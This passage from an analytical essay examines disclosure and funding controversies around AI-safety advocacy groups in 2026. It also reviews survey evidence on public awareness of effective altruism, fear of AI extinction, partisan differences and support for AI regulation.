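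A map is still useful for showing that a few donors fund many separate groups, or for revealing a conflict of interest, such as the link between Anthropic shares and some of METR's funding. Showing that someone directed a group requires other evidence, such as instructions, drafts or grant conditions.

Humans First comes closer to that standard, because incorporation records and a loan show that staff of the Center for AI Safety created it. According to The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot*, The New Republic accepted those facts but called the project honest coalition-building because its founders had handed it over to conservatives. Jordan Schachtel replied that nobody can hand over a genuine grassroots movement, because nobody owns one. He is right that the group did not begin as a grassroots movement, but people who joined later may still be sincere.

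Supporters of AI safety say its influence in 2026 came through more open means. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that Representative Greg Casar became worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares recalled that when he was due to meet one member of Congress, several others came too and asked how much time was left. Soares was lobbying, but under his own name. Zvi also argued that companies using fear as marketing would encourage their employees to talk about extinction, whereas many employees feel they must resign first. His point applies better to ordinary staff than to chief executives, who discuss the danger freely.

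### Where disclosure was poor

The movement's secrecy has sometimes made the suspicion worse. Tarbell identifies its main donors, but that does little to inform readers who see only an article, and NBC added its disclosure note only after OpenAI complained. Tarbell could make disclosure a condition of every placement.

The Future of Life Institute openly advertised grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for religious groups working on AI. But when evangelical leaders sent Trump a letter about AI in May 2025, representatives of the institute distributed it to journalists, according to The Dossier. The signatories may have been sincere, but the institute's help is relevant to judging how spontaneous the letter was.

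Irreplaceable, a campaign launched in August 2026, discloses much less, and its public pages name no donors. It wants AI paused and placed under public control, and it planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges that October. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reported that the campaign was offering organisers $2,000 a week. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship told effective altruists that the campaign had originated at the center.

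## What surveys show about the public's view

Most Americans have no opinion of effective altruism because they have never heard of it, so the hostility of officials and commentators is a poor guide to what the public thinks. Many more people have opinions about AI. Their views are generally closer to the safety movement's than to the Trump administration's, but they may not like the movement or even know that it exists.

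### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Awareness of effective altruism is hard to measure because people often claim to recognise names they don't know. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 12% of adults would select "Effective Altruism" from a list of terms they might have heard of. But 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

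The researchers therefore asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it, and rejected definitions copied from the internet. To pass the stricter of two tests, people had to refer clearly to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement. Fewer than 1% of adults would pass. The other test accepted vaguer answers and put awareness at 1–2%, or roughly three to five million people. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know the term, and awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45.

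Few people have heard of the movement's organisations or thinkers either. About 6% of adults said they had heard of GiveWell and 4% of Open Philanthropy, compared with 63% for Doctors Without Borders. They were no more likely to recognise MacAskill or Bostrom than a fake name. Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor, was recognised by 20%, at least ten times the share who could explain effective altruism.

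FTX does not seem to have made effective altruism widely known. In April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 adults for *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* and estimated awareness at 2.6% on a strict test and 6.7% on a looser one. Its early 2021 survey with CEA covered only students and was not representative. The estimates in *Pulse 2024*, based on 4,890 adults, were about the same as those of 2025. When so few people pass, small differences in how researchers judge the written answers can change the result a lot, so any drop since 2022 is unlikely to mean that millions of people forgot about the movement.

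### What people who know about it think

Among those who passed either test in 2025, 65–70% viewed effective altruism at least slightly positively and 20–28% viewed it negatively. In 2024, 38% of those who passed the strict test and 22% of those who passed the looser one viewed it negatively. The apparent improvement may be chance. One per cent of 5,600 people is 56, and in a group that small, a figure of 28% could easily be wrong by 12 points in either direction.

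People who had heard of FTX liked effective altruism less. Among respondents who passed the strict test, those who had heard of FTX gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not. The scandal probably explains some of this difference, but people who follow financial news may differ from others in many ways.

Rethink Priorities also briefly described effective altruism to people who did not know the term, mentioning cost-effective charities, global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. Of these people, 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. The positive share was down from 64% in 2024, and it fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Even so, 50% of Republicans were positive and 10% negative, compared with 67% and 4% of Democrats.

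The description was friendly, and few people object to charities that achieve more with each dollar. People who first hear of effective altruism from a Pentagon post denouncing it may react quite differently. All these answers also predate the administration's September 2026 campaign by more than a year.

### How many people fear extinction

The best-known recent figure on AI comes from a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. This means 37% saw a greater than moderate risk.

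Other 2026 polls on whether AI threatens human survival produced figures from 27% to 73%, largely because they asked different questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters considered extinction from AI likely. These results are compatible, because a person can be very concerned about a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction without thinking it likely.

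Some survey answers may not reflect settled beliefs. Android Central reported that most Americans in an October 2025 Yahoo poll of 1,770 adults thought AI would one day destroy humanity. But 61% of respondents also thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A machine could be dangerous without being smarter than people, but many respondents had probably not tried to reconcile the two answers.

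A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a Forum discussion of a 2023 poll, warned that people asked about an unfamiliar idea will always give an answer, and that such answers do not affect how they vote. Jain's poll fits that warning, since only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and most of those who thought extinction was likely left it out. However, the poll ended in early June, before the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation drew so much attention to AI risk.

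### The split between the parties

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, though many Republicans are too. The table combines the polls already described with YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, and an AP-NORC poll from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

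| Poll, autumn 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% of Harris voters | 61% of Trump voters |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| Economist/YouGov | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
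| ABC News/Washington Post | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

In 2023, YouGov found that similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned about AI ending humanity. A commenter in the Forum discussion guessed that AI risk would eventually become a liberal issue. Liberals have since become much more worried while conservatives' concern has stayed about the same, so the guess was partly right.

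The partisan split also began before September's campaign. In early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

### What people want the government to do

Support for regulation is much broader than fear of extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, the administration's main argument against slowing down. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

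Support for a halt is harder to measure because it depends on the alternatives offered. Politico's poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, the first option described AI as already good enough and proposed a pause to reduce the risks, while the second mentioned the important benefits of more advanced AI. Respondents preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. Trump voters also preferred it, by 44% to 40%, but that lead could be due to chance.

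When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who chose a pause in Politico's poll might therefore have accepted a slowdown instead. The public seems closer to Amodei's proposal for a slower pace than to Sanders and Casar's for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

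The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reported that 52% of respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to, with Democrats and Republicans broadly in agreement. The question did not mention the possibility of a federal law cancelling stricter state rules, so the result does not show that people would accept one.

The public has different priorities from people who work on AI takeover. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Far fewer saw a high risk of extinction. People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also rated immediate harms as more probable.

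The public can fear AI without trusting the people who warn about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Politico's poll, about half thought executives who warned of human extinction were sincere, and 26% called the warnings marketing.

### How much attention the September campaign attracted

Geoffrey Miller said the campaign reached tens of millions of newcomers. If he was right, its audience was several times the number of Americans who could explain effective altruism in 2025.

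A Forum reader cited Bella Forristal's Wikipedia figures against him. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, she wrote that the episode looked smaller than the OpenAI board crisis of 2023 and much smaller than FTX. Wikipedia visits had risen to about ten times their normal rate after FTX collapsed. In autumn 2026, interest still seemed to be rising over the long term, but it had fallen a lot in the most recent 30 days.

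Miller replied that Trump supporters angry about effective altruism were unlikely to read an encyclopedia article about the movement before attacking it. Another reader thought X users seldom click links, so page views might reflect only people who look into a subject closely. Forristal agreed that the measure was imperfect but knew of no better one.

Page views also do not show what visitors thought, how many different people visited or where they lived. A student writing an essay counts the same as someone who has just turned against effective altruists. Forristal's figures are reasonable evidence that fewer people were curious enough to look the movement up than after FTX collapsed, but they are little evidence of how many had seen it insulted.

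### Whether the campaign changed opinion

Nolan and Forlini wrote in late September that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have *grown*" since the campaign began, citing the 63% figure from a Politico poll. But a single poll cannot show a change, and this one ended on 15 September, only a day after Trump called fears of AI a hoax and just as the Pentagon's slogan was spreading.

Few surveys asked the same question before and after. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. But the question was not about extinction, and opinion could have moved in both directions between the polls.

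YouGov has asked a more relevant question since 2023, about concern that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The table draws on YouGov's first report, YouGov (2023) and MarketingProfs. In 2025 YouGov reported that concern had risen since March of that year, so the recent increase began well before the administration attacked effective altruism. Other measures of public opinion on AI were also poor before the attack. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

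If concern rose further in September, the campaign is only one possible cause. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace came in the same week, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its polling to that week's warnings. The campaign's slogan about Americanism was not aimed at Britons, so the warnings probably explain more of their worry than the campaign does. The campaign might also have kept some Republicans from becoming more worried, which would not appear in polls as a fall in concern.

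The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, conducted in February–March and June–July 2026 with the same core questions and a panel recruited by random sampling. A third survey could allow a better comparison by showing how opinion about AI changed after the summer, though it could not show which event changed it.

The closest equivalent for opinion about effective altruism itself would be another round of Rethink Priorities' survey. Its strict test counts people who can state the philosophy and people who mention a scandal or a controversial figure, so it could pick up both new supporters and new critics. It would miss people who remember only that effective altruism is supposed to be un-American.
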